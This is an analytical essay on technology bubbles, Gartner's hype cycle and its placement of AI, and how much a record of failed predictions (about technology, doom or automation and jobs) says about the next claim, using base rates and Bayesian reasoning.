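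The money, however, came from a small circle of rich Clevelanders who knew Brush or trusted someone who did, and no bubble formed. They seem to have bought shares for the income, and few sold early. Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900, and before then the local papers quoted share prices for only two of the companies connected with Brush. Promoters of dubious lighting companies tried perhaps forty times to raise money from the public, but there is little evidence that they raised much.

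In London, the Anglo-American Brush company had the rights to the same lamps and sold exclusive rights for particular areas to a series of smaller companies, known as "little Brushes". British electrical companies registered in the first five months of 1882 had permission to raise a total of £9 million. The market turned in mid-May, when Anglo-American Brush's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days of trading.

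Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference mainly to the stock exchanges. The London exchange would list any company whose shares people wanted to trade and charged lower commissions than New York's. Its traders settled accounts once a fortnight, so a speculator could buy shares without having the money and hope to sell at a profit before payment was due. New York required settlement the next day and mostly kept small companies out. Even in 1914, the average company listed in New York was about five times as large as the average one in London.

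American journalists wrote about the marvel of the light, while British journalists also wrote about the opportunity to invest in it. Part of this difference came from the exchanges, since American readers had little chance to buy the shares.

Goldfarb and Kirsch warn that a single example should never convince anyone, and the two cities differed in more than their stock markets. London, for instance, had far more people with savings to invest. But both cities had the same lamps, so the quality of the invention can't explain why only one had a bubble. Whether a bubble forms depends heavily on who can buy shares, which has little to do with how useful the technology will be.

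The past rate of bubbles may not apply today, because buying shares has become much easier. An American who admired Brush's lamps in 1879 had almost no way to invest in them, whereas people can now buy shares on their phones within minutes. Other things being equal, inventions today should set off bubbles more often than nineteenth-century inventions did.

The bubble may have harmed the technology too. After the crash, gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a restrictive law on electric lighting, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit. Electric light eventually succeeded in Britain too, but British companies had lost years of experience.

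### What happens after an industry's shares double

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for research on asset prices, doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. He counts a price rise as a bubble only if a strong decline can be predicted. If such bubbles existed, investors should be able to find shares that have risen a great deal and predict that they will do badly.

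Greenwood and colleagues tested this on US share prices from 1926 to 2014, divided into 48 industries. They looked for every time an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent in two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. An industry that returned 130 percent would qualify if the market returned 20 percent, but not if the market returned 60 percent. They also required a return of at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump.

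Only 40 cases, which the paper calls run-ups, met the test. Within two years, 21 of them crashed, meaning prices fell by at least 40 percent from some point after the run-up. The falls were usually sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost 20 percent or more in a single month.

Greenwood and colleagues then repeated the analysis with lower and higher thresholds. Each threshold applies both to the industry's return and to how far that return exceeded the market's.

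| Run-up in two years | Number of cases | Crashed within the next two years | Average return over those two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | +3 points |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | +1 point |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 0 |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | −14 points |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | −10 points |

Across all industries and periods, the chance of a crash within two years was 14 percent. A run-up of 50 percent raised that chance only modestly, while one of 150 percent made a crash far more likely than not.

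The highest figure comes from only 15 cases, 12 of which were crashes. If the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent. The range is wider than that because they were not independent. Of the 40 run-ups, for example, four came in the boom of 1928 and 1929 and another four were part of the internet boom.

Data from other countries support the pattern, though less strongly. Greenwood and colleagues found 107 run-ups of at least 100 percent in 31 countries, and half of them ended in a crash. Among run-ups of at least 150 percent, two-thirds did. Crashes were also more common overall in those markets, with a rate of 24 percent in any two-year period.

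Crashes became more likely after larger run-ups, but further large gains did not. The chance that shares would beat a safe investment by 40 percent over the next two years was 20 percent after a run-up of 50 percent, and 13 percent after one of 150 percent. If larger run-ups simply occurred in more volatile industries, whose prices swing a lot in both directions, large gains should have become more likely too. Adjusting for an industry's volatility before the run-up weakened the link between run-ups and crashes only a little.

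### Why average returns stay ordinary

More than half of these industries crashed, yet investors in them did no worse than the market on average, partly because the other industries did very well. Over the two years after the run-up, the 21 industries that crashed returned −42 percent on average, and the 19 that didn't returned 46 percent. The average across all 40 was almost exactly zero, about the same as the market's return over the same periods.

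The other reason is that prices often rose further before they fell. In the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked six months after the run-up on average, having risen another 30 percent. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999. They rose 113 percent over the next 17 months before losing 68 percent, which left them 32 percent below their March 1999 price. Shares in precious metal companies met it in December 1979, gained 108 percent in nine months and then lost nearly half their value. This counts as a crash, but someone who bought in December 1979 was still 9 percent ahead after two years.

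So Fama is roughly right about returns, but wrong if he is claiming that nothing about the future is predictable. After a run-up of 100 percent, a crash is much more likely, but an investor has no reason to expect a below-average return. After larger run-ups, average returns fell well behind the market, so even his view of returns becomes doubtful there, although with so few cases this could be chance.

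These results also fit with Sorescu and colleagues' finding that shareholders in innovating companies beat the market over the whole course of a bubble. Those shareholders bought before prices rose, whereas the investors in Greenwood and colleagues' study bought after the shares had at least doubled and so missed much of the gain.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. In those that crashed, more companies had issued new shares, volatility had increased more, and the price rise had sped up towards the end. Newer companies had also gained more than older ones, and the stock market as a whole was more expensive relative to earnings. Heavy trading was common in both groups. Fast-growing sales had some predictive value abroad but didn't distinguish the two groups in the United States, where an industry could crash even when demand for its products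 was real.

Software appears on the list three times. Its shares rose another 128 percent in the two years after the run-up of August 1978, and 42 percent after the run-up of October 1992. After the run-up of March 1999 they fell 36 percent, after first rising 59 percent. Someone who warned of a crash each time would have been wrong the first two times and right the third, while software became steadily more important to the economy. The aircraft industry met the test four times between 1939 and 1976 and didn't crash within two years of any of them.

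Crashes are rarer for whole national markets. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* reports a study by economist William Goetzmann of 42 stock markets between 1900 and 2014. When a market had at least doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gain only 10 percent of the time. This is compatible with the 53 percent rate found by Greenwood and colleagues, because a national market spreads its risks over many industries and prices have to halve to undo a doubling, whereas they counted any fall of 40 percent. But someone who wants to sound alarming or reassuring can choose whichever rate suits them.

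A crash doesn't prove that these investors were foolish. Greenwood and colleagues point out that prices can rise on good news and fall on a later disappointment. Many of the run-ups on their list, such as those in restaurants, tobacco and coal, had no obvious connection with a new technology.

### Whether a bubble counts against an invention

Sorescu and colleagues' figure of 73 percent limits how much a bubble can count against a technology. Suppose someone thinks a new technology has an even chance of becoming major, and then learns that it has a bubble. In the worst case for the technology, every minor technology has a bubble. Among 100 major and 100 minor technologies, 73 of the major ones and all 100 of the minor ones would then have bubbles. The chance that a technology with a bubble is major would be 73 in 173, or 42 percent, so the bubble would lower the estimate by at most 8 percentage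 points.

If minor technologies have bubbles less often than major ones, a bubble is evidence that a technology is major. For example, if about a third of minor technologies had bubbles, the estimated chance that a technology with a bubble is major would rise to 69 percent. It is plausible that minor technologies have bubbles less often, since the bubbles in Sorescu and colleagues' sample were larger for more radical inventions. But neither that sample nor Goldfarb and Kirsch's can confirm it, because both contain only inventions that people later judged to be major. For the same reason, they can't show how often a heavily promoted technology becomes major.

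The 73 percent is the share of major innovations that had bubbles. People who cite it to show that a bubble is a sign of a great invention confuse it with the share of technologies with bubbles that became major. That share depends on the missing cases, the technologies that had bubbles but came to little. If 37 major innovations and 37 disappointing technologies had bubbles, half of the technologies with bubbles became major. If 370 disappointing technologies had bubbles, only one in eleven became major.

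The 73 percent figure may be too high, because a spectacular boom and crash can make an invention more famous and so more likely to appear on a historian's list. If the true rate were 50 percent, the worst case would lower an even chance of success to 33 percent instead of 42 percent. A bubble would then be stronger evidence against a technology, but still far from showing that it will fail.

Greenwood and colleagues avoid this kind of hindsight because they include every industry whose shares rose far enough, whatever happened to it afterward. Their base rate is therefore the best of the three for judging the risk of a crash. But they tracked only share prices, so their study doesn't show how often the technology behind a boom goes on to transform the economy.

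## Whether new technologies follow a hype cycle

Many people use the hype cycle to predict what will happen to a technology after a boom. It is the path a technology supposedly follows from excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. Gartner, an American firm that advises businesses on technology, introduced the idea in 1995. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, the firm creates more than 100 charts a year showing how far along this path various technologies are.

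### What the curve shows

The curve grew out of a more modest observation by Howard Fosdick, who wrote in a trade magazine in 1992 that publicity for an innovation peaks well before companies' computing departments find it useful. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph for a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Gerard, a system administrator who writes about blockchain, points out that Fosdick never assumed a technology would recover after the publicity faded. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell technologies that would fail from those that had a chance.

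Fenn's version has five phases, which Linden and Fenn (2003) describe in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Phase | What is supposed to happen |
|---|---|
| Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger") | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity, usually before a usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply, but almost nobody uses the technology yet |
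| Trough of disillusionment | Early products disappoint, press interest fades, and suppliers merge or fail |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products and practical experience show what the technology is good for |
| Plateau of productivity | Ordinary use takes off, typically once about 30 percent of the intended users have adopted the technology |

The meaning of the curve's height is unclear. The 2003 chart labels the vertical axis "visibility", and later charts label it "expectations". Visibility can rise while expectations fall, as when a technology fails notoriously. Linden and Fenn also attribute the first rise mainly to media speculation and the second mainly to better performance and growing use, so the curve starts by plotting publicity and ends by plotting success. If it plotted publicity throughout, it would end low, because they say the hype typically disappears once a technology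 is mature.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. They give more weight to hype in the early phases and to maturity in the later ones. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* reports that they also consider stock market activity, press mentions and enquiries from clients. The same technology can be in different phases for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

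### Tests against Gartner's own charts

In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a study of how Gartner's old charts had turned out, found none and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Mullany went through the yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000 and found that few technologies had passed through a recognisable cycle. The charts had also missed most of the important technologies in their early years. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, and had never been shown at the peak.

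Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle. People think it does because they remember only the technologies that survived and misremember what they once predicted.

The charts' timing was also unreliable. The first one, in 1995, showed speech recognition as almost mature. Nineteen years later, it was the only technology on the plateau in the chart that The Register (2014) described.

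*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) extended Mullany's work by tracing breakthrough technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and adding its own calculations. About a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again.

If four in ten technologies that fall into the trough recover, and those that recover make up a fifth of all the technologies, then about half of the total fell into it. The other half either succeeded without a slump or dropped out of sight in some other way. This estimate is rough because *The Economist* may not have used the same set of technologies for both figures.

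The six-in-ten figure may also be too high, since some of those technologies could still recover. Machine learning would have looked like a failure in several earlier decades. The analysis also relies on Gartner's placements, which are opinions. Ethan Mollick told the newspaper that it was hard to say anything definitive with this kind of data.

Academic researchers Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert had similar difficulties when they looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records. *The hype cycle model* (2016) reports the inconsistencies they found and suggests that researchers could study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without adopting Gartner's model.

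All three tests cover only technologies that Gartner thought worth charting, so the figures leave out most failures. Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies a year and picks a small number for its best-known chart (25 in the 2024 edition), partly for their potential to transform business.

### Overshoot, disappointment and recovery

The hype cycle combines three claims, some better supported than others. One is that people expect too much of a new technology at first. Old forecasts that failed suggest this is common, but it doesn't always happen. *The Economist* found no euphoria or bust in cloud computing, and solar power seems to be spreading in much the same way. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated how well AI would do on mathematics tests.

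Another claim is that disappointment follows, which is true almost by definition if expectations were inflated. Gartner writes of its 2025 chart that a technology "inevitably fails to meet those unrealistic expectations", but this doesn't help in deciding whether today's expectations are unrealistic. By the rough calculation above, a technology on Gartner's charts has about an even chance of falling into the trough.

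The claim that recovery follows disappointment has the least support. People cite Britain's railways and the internet because they recovered from a crash and became part of ordinary life. Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains), 3D printers in every home and carbon nanotubes also went from euphoria to disappointment, but had not recovered in any meaningful way by 2024.

### Why the curve fits almost any outcome

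A forecast has to rule something out. Gartner's curve rules out very little, because Linden and Fenn list so many exceptions to it:

- "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough.
- "Phoenix" technologies go through enthusiasm and disillusionment again and again. Artificial intelligence was one of the examples.
- "Ghost" technologies work, but too few people want them. They stay in the trough until they become obsolete or re-emerge.
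- "Extinct" technologies die before reaching the plateau.

Video on demand was a ghost technology in 2003, but many people now watch television this way. This is consistent with the report, since ghost technologies may re-emerge, but so would video on demand disappearing have been.

The timing is equally flexible. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for a fast technology, five to eight for a normal one and one or two decades for a slow one. Mark Raskino, another Gartner analyst, told *The Irish Times* that cycles can last from 10 to 30 years. If a technology has been in the trough for a decade, its supporters can always say that it is a slow one.

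Experts can disagree about whether the same technology followed the curve. Gartner placed cloud computing in the trough in 2014, while *The Economist* later described its rise as more or less a straight line. Both views are defensible, because businesses can be disappointed with a product while buying more of it every year.

Individual charts have sometimes done well. Gartner's admirers credit a 1999 chart on internet business with predicting the dot-com bust and the recovery after it. That was a useful warning at the time, but with so many charts, some would look accurate by luck.

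The hype cycle curve would be a forecast if it specified a measure and a date. An analyst might predict that business spending on a technology will fall by a fifth within two years and pass its old peak within ten.

### How supporters and critics misread it

Promoters of a failing technology tend to cite the hype cycle's trough as evidence that the technology will recover. Gerard describes supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain doing this whenever things went badly. The argument is especially weak in the trough, because the early trials have failed and the successes that would show the technology's value haven't happened yet. Promoters would have a better argument if they could point to people who already depend on the technology for something they couldn't do before.

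Supporters of AI have made the same argument. When enthusiasm dipped in the summer of 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith told *The Economist* that AI would be like every other technology, with an expensive build-out, a huge bust and then a slow revival. He may be right about AI, but most technologies don't follow that path, so the history of other technologies is a poor reason to expect it. By *The Economist*'s estimate, a technology in the trough has about a 40 percent chance of recovering, before accounting for anything specific to that technology.

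Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat excitement as proof that a trough is coming. Calling the present the peak of inflated expectations assumes that expectations are too high and will rise no further. In a technology's second year, excitement about it can look the same whether or not it goes on to succeed.

### Where Gartner has placed AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has moved along Gartner's curve in the expected order. It was at the peak in 2023, when Gartner expected it to bring transformational benefits within two to five years, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Emergent AI Will Have a Profound Impact on Business and Society*. In 2024 Gartner judged it to be past the peak. It was in the trough by August 2025 (BigDATAwire, 2025), and in January 2026 Gartner said AI would stay there throughout the year. AI agents, which carry out tasks with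 some independence, were at the peak in Gartner's 2025 chart and again in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*.

Gartner's analysts chose the positions, so this orderly progress is not evidence for the curve. Testing the positions requires checking whether interest and investment really fell.

In March 2025 Gartner forecast that spending on generative AI would grow 76 percent that year even though expectations of it were declining, which one of its analysts called a paradox. Its forecast for growth in all AI spending in 2026 rose from 44 percent in January to 47 percent in May and 49.5 percent by September. By then it expected spending to total $2.7 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. Gartner had added AI assistants for consumers to the forecast, which may account for part of the last increase.

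Much of this money comes from technology companies building data centres, so it is weak evidence that their customers are satisfied, and many are not. In a Gartner survey, only 22 percent of organisations had successfully extended AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. According to the 2025 forecast, companies' first trials also had high failure rates.

A study by Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez looked for the trough in other data, including venture capital, new start-ups, website visits, Google searches and news coverage. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, reports that they found strong growth overall. News coverage fluctuated, and website traffic dipped in mid-2023, possibly because students were on holiday. These measures don't show whether companies that kept paying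 for AI got much from it. But the overall growth is evidence against a general loss of interest, which is part of Gartner's definition of the trough.

Companies have been disappointed with many of their AI projects while investment and use have kept growing, and Gartner's single curve can't show both at once.

Adoption figures fit the curve no better. Linden and Fenn wrote that use is often well below 5 percent when a technology starts to climb out of the trough. In October 2025, Gartner expected generative AI to be in the trough in 2026, but described generative AI features as "ubiquitous" in the software that businesses already had. Businesses do not necessarily use the features they have, though, and according to official figures, only about 5 percent of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services in 2024.

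A technology's place on the curve also depends on what it is called. In July 2026, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* said that assistants such as ChatGPT would soon reach the plateau. In September, according to ITmedia, Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI" at the peak, using the term for the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models power those assistants, and Gartner had generative AI as a whole in the trough. Someone arguing about AI could therefore cite a 2026 Gartner chart for almost any position.

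Gartner's forecasts about agents are more useful than its placement of agents on the hype cycle curve, because the forecasts include numbers and dates. In its 2026 survey, 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. In October 2026 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. The expected adoption and the cancellations could both happen, since a company can cancel several projects and keep one that works.

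## What a record of failed claims proves about the next one

When people answer "this time is different" with a list of past failures, they are relying on a short argument:

1. Past claims of this kind were wrong.
2. The present claim is of this kind.
3. So the present claim is probably wrong.

People cite past failed claims against enthusiasts who promise a new era and against critics who warn of disaster. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on failed prophecies of doom, accepts this argument as technically valid but calls it weak because it naively extends a past trend. How weak it is depends partly on whether the past claims were actually wrong.

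### Whether the past claims were wrong

In a 2023 debate on AI, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, listed earlier fears about technology. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church thought printing would make it lose control of doctrine, and some people thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* objects that lists like this contain only technologies that turned out to be safe. They leave out airships because the people who said airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right. A list made this way would contain only groundless fears even if most warnings had been correct.

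A reader of that essay replied that many of these technologies weren't safe at first. Engines often caught fire, and engineers learned from the fires to add firewalls and extinguishing systems. This is a better argument than the list because it gives a reason to expect new technologies to become safe. But it applies only to technologies whose early failures leave people able to find and fix the fault.

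Some of the fears on these lists also came true. The Church lost control of doctrine in much of Europe after Martin Luther's followers took up printing. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 argued that such fears often come true: machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses became breeding grounds for revolution, and people with books memorised less poetry. The blogger thinks that the benefits were worth it, and that the critics exaggerated by predicting the ruin of society instead of narrower harms, such as rebels meeting in coffee houses. The essay offers no data, though its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works needs supporting evidence.

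Warnings about a new technology are hard to score when they are partly right. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, wrote to the city's ruler attacking the printing press. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that he feared printed copies of Ovid would teach girls to sin, and that printers would take away scribes' livelihoods. Few people today would consider cheap copies of Ovid a disaster, but printers did take away scribes' livelihoods.

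A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people concluded that the alarm had been unnecessary. Nobody can say how much would have gone wrong without the repairs.

Predictions of human extinction are a special case. As *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out, anyone who looks back on them will find that they all failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to look back. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this effect the anthropic shadow. It makes humanity's survival so far weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The effect doesn't apply to claims about jobs, growth or share prices, because people would still be around to see those come true.

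### Harmless coffee and atomic energy

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, wrote in 2024 about the argument that fears about AI will prove groundless because fears about coffee did. He compared it to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander then admitted that he had liked an argument with the same fault. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about the dangers of AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But the story shows only that one expert was wrong once. Experts were right, for example, that perpetual-motion machines are impossible.

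Either story might still remind people of many similar cases. People who hear about coffee may remember the panic over violent video games, but they could just as well remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. Alexander concluded that such examples count only if somebody first shows that false alarms outnumber misses. He thought nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

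To estimate the chance that a particular warning is right, we need to compare false warnings with correct ones, including the correct ones that people ignored. Dangers that nobody warned about don't affect that estimate, but they help us decide how far to relax when nobody is worried.

How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose history contains 1,000 warnings, half of them groundless. A speaker looking for a groundless warning has 500 to choose from, so producing one is no evidence that most warnings are groundless. Finding nine groundless warnings in a random sample of ten would be good evidence.

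Even a fair sample of past claims helps only if the present claim is of the same kind. Fear of coffee and fear of AI are both fears of something new, but novelty alone doesn't make a thing safe. The record is more reassuring if AI is classed with consumer goods than if it is classed with weapons. The argument's second premise therefore needs its own support, such as a cause that made the earlier fears groundless and still applies.

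### An attempt to count false alarms

The closest thing to the count Alexander asked for covers health and the environment. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk didn't exist.

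| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was swine flu. In 1976, after an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and 40 million people had the injection before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The other three were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

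The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article for the Cambridge Network that this definition leaves out any scare on which no government acted. The objection is fair, because the 11 unregulated alarms include the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the MMR vaccine and autism, which are false alarms in the ordinary sense. Adding all 11 brings the total to 15, or 17 percent. If all 32 uncertain cases also proved groundless, the total would be 47, or 53 percent.

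Even under that extreme assumption, nearly half the cases do not count as false alarms, although the people who compiled the list were looking for false alarms. The list included acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. So published lists of false alarms are unreliable evidence for the first premise.

Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses. Their study can't establish this, because they searched only for alleged false alarms, while the agency's previous volume covered only misses. Most of their cases also involve chemicals, food and medicines, so they give no base rate for claims that a technology will transform the economy.

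### How evidence can outweigh a bad record

Suppose that 10 of 100 promoted technologies transform the economy. People call all 10 transformative in advance, but they say the same about 40 of the others. Of these 50 claims, 80 percent are wrong, so the prior probability that the next such claim is right is 20 percent.

Now suppose that these technologies differ in a way people can observe early, such as whether the cost of using them has fallen steadily for ten years. It has for 80 percent of the technologies that go on to transform the economy and for 10 percent of the 40 that don't.

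| | Claims that were right | Claims that were wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| With the sign | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Without the sign | 2 | 36 | 5% |

Of the 12 claims with the sign, 8 are right, so a claim with the sign is twice as likely to be right as wrong, even though the overall record is as bad as before. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability. Based on the record alone, the odds that a claim is right are 1 to 4. The sign is eight times as common among right claims as among wrong ones, so finding it multiplies those odds by eight, which makes them 8 to 4, or 2 to 1.

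The record of failed claims is the starting point for judging a new one, but evidence that distinguishes the present case can outweigh it. A sceptic who answers such evidence by citing the record again counts the record twice.

The worse the record, the stronger the evidence a new claim needs. With 990 wrong claims instead of 40, the same sign would be present in 99 of them. Only 8 of the 107 claims with the sign would then be right, or about 7 percent.

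The sign also has to be rare among the failures. Heavy investment and praise from famous people are probably common among successes and failures alike. If 80 percent of the right claims and 60 percent of the wrong ones had such support, a claim with it would have a 25 percent chance of being right, compared with 20 percent for claims in general. It is hard to find out how often a sign appears among failures, and an error can change the result a lot. If the falling costs had been present in 20 percent of the wrong claims instead of 10, a claim with that sign would have a one-half chance of being right instead of two-thirds.

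### The argument as a check on enthusiasm

The best defence of the argument from past failures is that many people can't judge the technical evidence. During a boom, much of that evidence comes from people with something to sell, who choose whatever looks most impressive. A listener who starts by giving the claim a 20 percent chance of being right, and asks whether the failed technologies looked just as impressive, is harder to mislead than one who starts with no record in mind.

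In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker grants that most predicted catastrophes don't happen, and that expecting things to go on roughly as before is a reasonable default for most questions. This is consistent with the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the no-change rule did well over the short term. But Zucker objects that when there is no relevant precedent, experts too often keep to the default until the evidence against it is undeniable.

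A rule can also be right nearly all the time and still be useless. Alexander (2022) gives several examples in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, including a night guard who assumes every noise is the wind and an expert who dismisses every claim that a new technology will change everything. The guard is right almost every night, but he was hired to catch the rare intruder. The expert's dismissals likewise tell us nothing about any particular technology, and a long run of success may make the expert more confident by the time the rule fails.

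Whether to act on a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how likely it is to be true. Suppose a warning has a 5 percent chance of being right, and the event would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so it is worth spending $1 million to prevent the event, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will be wrong. An investor should pay very little for a promise with the same 5 percent chance of coming true, unless the possible gain is enormous.

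### What ten failures in a row imply

Even if every known claim of a kind has failed, the next one may still have a small chance of success, because a small chance also usually produces a run of failures. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for estimating that chance, now called the rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten failures, it is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

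The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that before the first attempt all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of failures makes high values of *p* implausible but leaves very low values plausible. The average of *p*, weighted by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 1/(*n* + 2).

The chance of success falls slowly as failures accumulate. Under the same assumptions, after ten failures there is still a 10 in 21 chance that at least one of the next ten attempts will succeed. It would be reasonable to dismiss any one of those ten claims, but a prediction that all of them will fail is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

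However, Laplace's formula starts with a generous 1 in 2 chance before any attempts. Few people would give those odds to the claim that an invention will outdo electricity. Someone who started at 1 in 10, with about as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, would lower that estimate to 1 in 20 after ten failures.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats the tenth attempt as no different from the first. It doesn't apply if later attempts are better funded, build on earlier discoveries or use more powerful machines.

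### Why a run of failures can end at the first success

Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example of cases that are not alike. A patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 milligrams, and later against 500, but the patient takes both doses and is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

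The risk rose with each dose, because any drug is toxic in a large enough amount. Yet Laplace's rule would have put the risk of the fourth dose at 1 in 5, lower than the risk of the third. The harmless doses showed that those amounts were safe for this patient, but were little evidence about an amount twice as large.

A prediction can be wrong many times before it is right. If someone had repeated Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years every year, the first 30 predictions would have been wrong, and the one made in 1987, ten years before Deep Blue's win, would have been right. Someone judging by the record alone would have been most confident that the prediction was wrong in the year it was first correct.

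This defence works only if there is reason to think the chance is rising. Alexander contrasts the doctor with a pundit who says before every election that the winners will abolish elections. Nothing makes that more likely with each election, so the repeated failures should count against the pundit. Someone who wants to excuse a run of failed predictions about a technology therefore has to name what has been increasing and explain why more of it should eventually bring the predicted result.

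A failed prediction also counts more heavily against a forecaster who was more confident. Suppose one person thinks each step in a series carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, another thinks the steps carry none, and we consider them equally likely to be right. After three steps without a disaster, the chance that the worried person is right falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent. If that person had put the risk at 90 percent each time, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. A few safe steps are therefore a good reason to stop listening to someone who confidently predicted disaster, but not to someone who warned of a small risk.

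Critics of AI safety often overlook this difference. Some point out that people called for safety tests on earlier AI models, which then proved harmless, and conclude that the same people are wrong about the next ones. Alexander replies that asking for a test at each stage is like the doctor's advice. They would have made a failed prediction only if they had said that the earlier models would cause a disaster.

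### Two centuries of predictions that machines would end work

Predictions that machines will leave most people without work are a hard case for both sides, because their record of failure is long and the reasons for it are fairly well understood. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces the fear back to the eighteenth century. In 1772 the British writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would take away the work of thousands. In 1935 Ewan Clague, later the US commissioner of labor statistics, expected machines to displace workers faster than the economy could find them new jobs. In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader's forecast that by 2025 as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people wanted.

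Mokyr and his co-authors, all economic historians, conclude that the predictions of widespread unemployment were mostly wrong. During the Industrial Revolution, workers complained more about long hours and bad factory conditions than about a lack of work.

Predictions about particular trades were much more accurate. After 1815, factories rapidly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting in Britain. Factory wages were rising, but real incomes fell for most people who worked at home or as independent craftsmen. Wages in general rose slowly, by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s according to one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working life to reflect the growth in productivity.

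Economic historians call part of this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed in Manchester that profits were rising while wages were not. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, lived through it. According to Transformer, they were mostly skilled workers and never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed as many as a million people. Their name later came to mean anyone foolishly opposed to progress. Many of them were nevertheless right about their own future, and knowing that total employment would hold up would not have helped a Yorkshire cloth-finisher in 1812.

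Machines also removed about half of each person's work, as predicted. In the industrialised West, the average worker's annual hours fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Few people minded, because most of the reduction came as shorter days and longer holidays.

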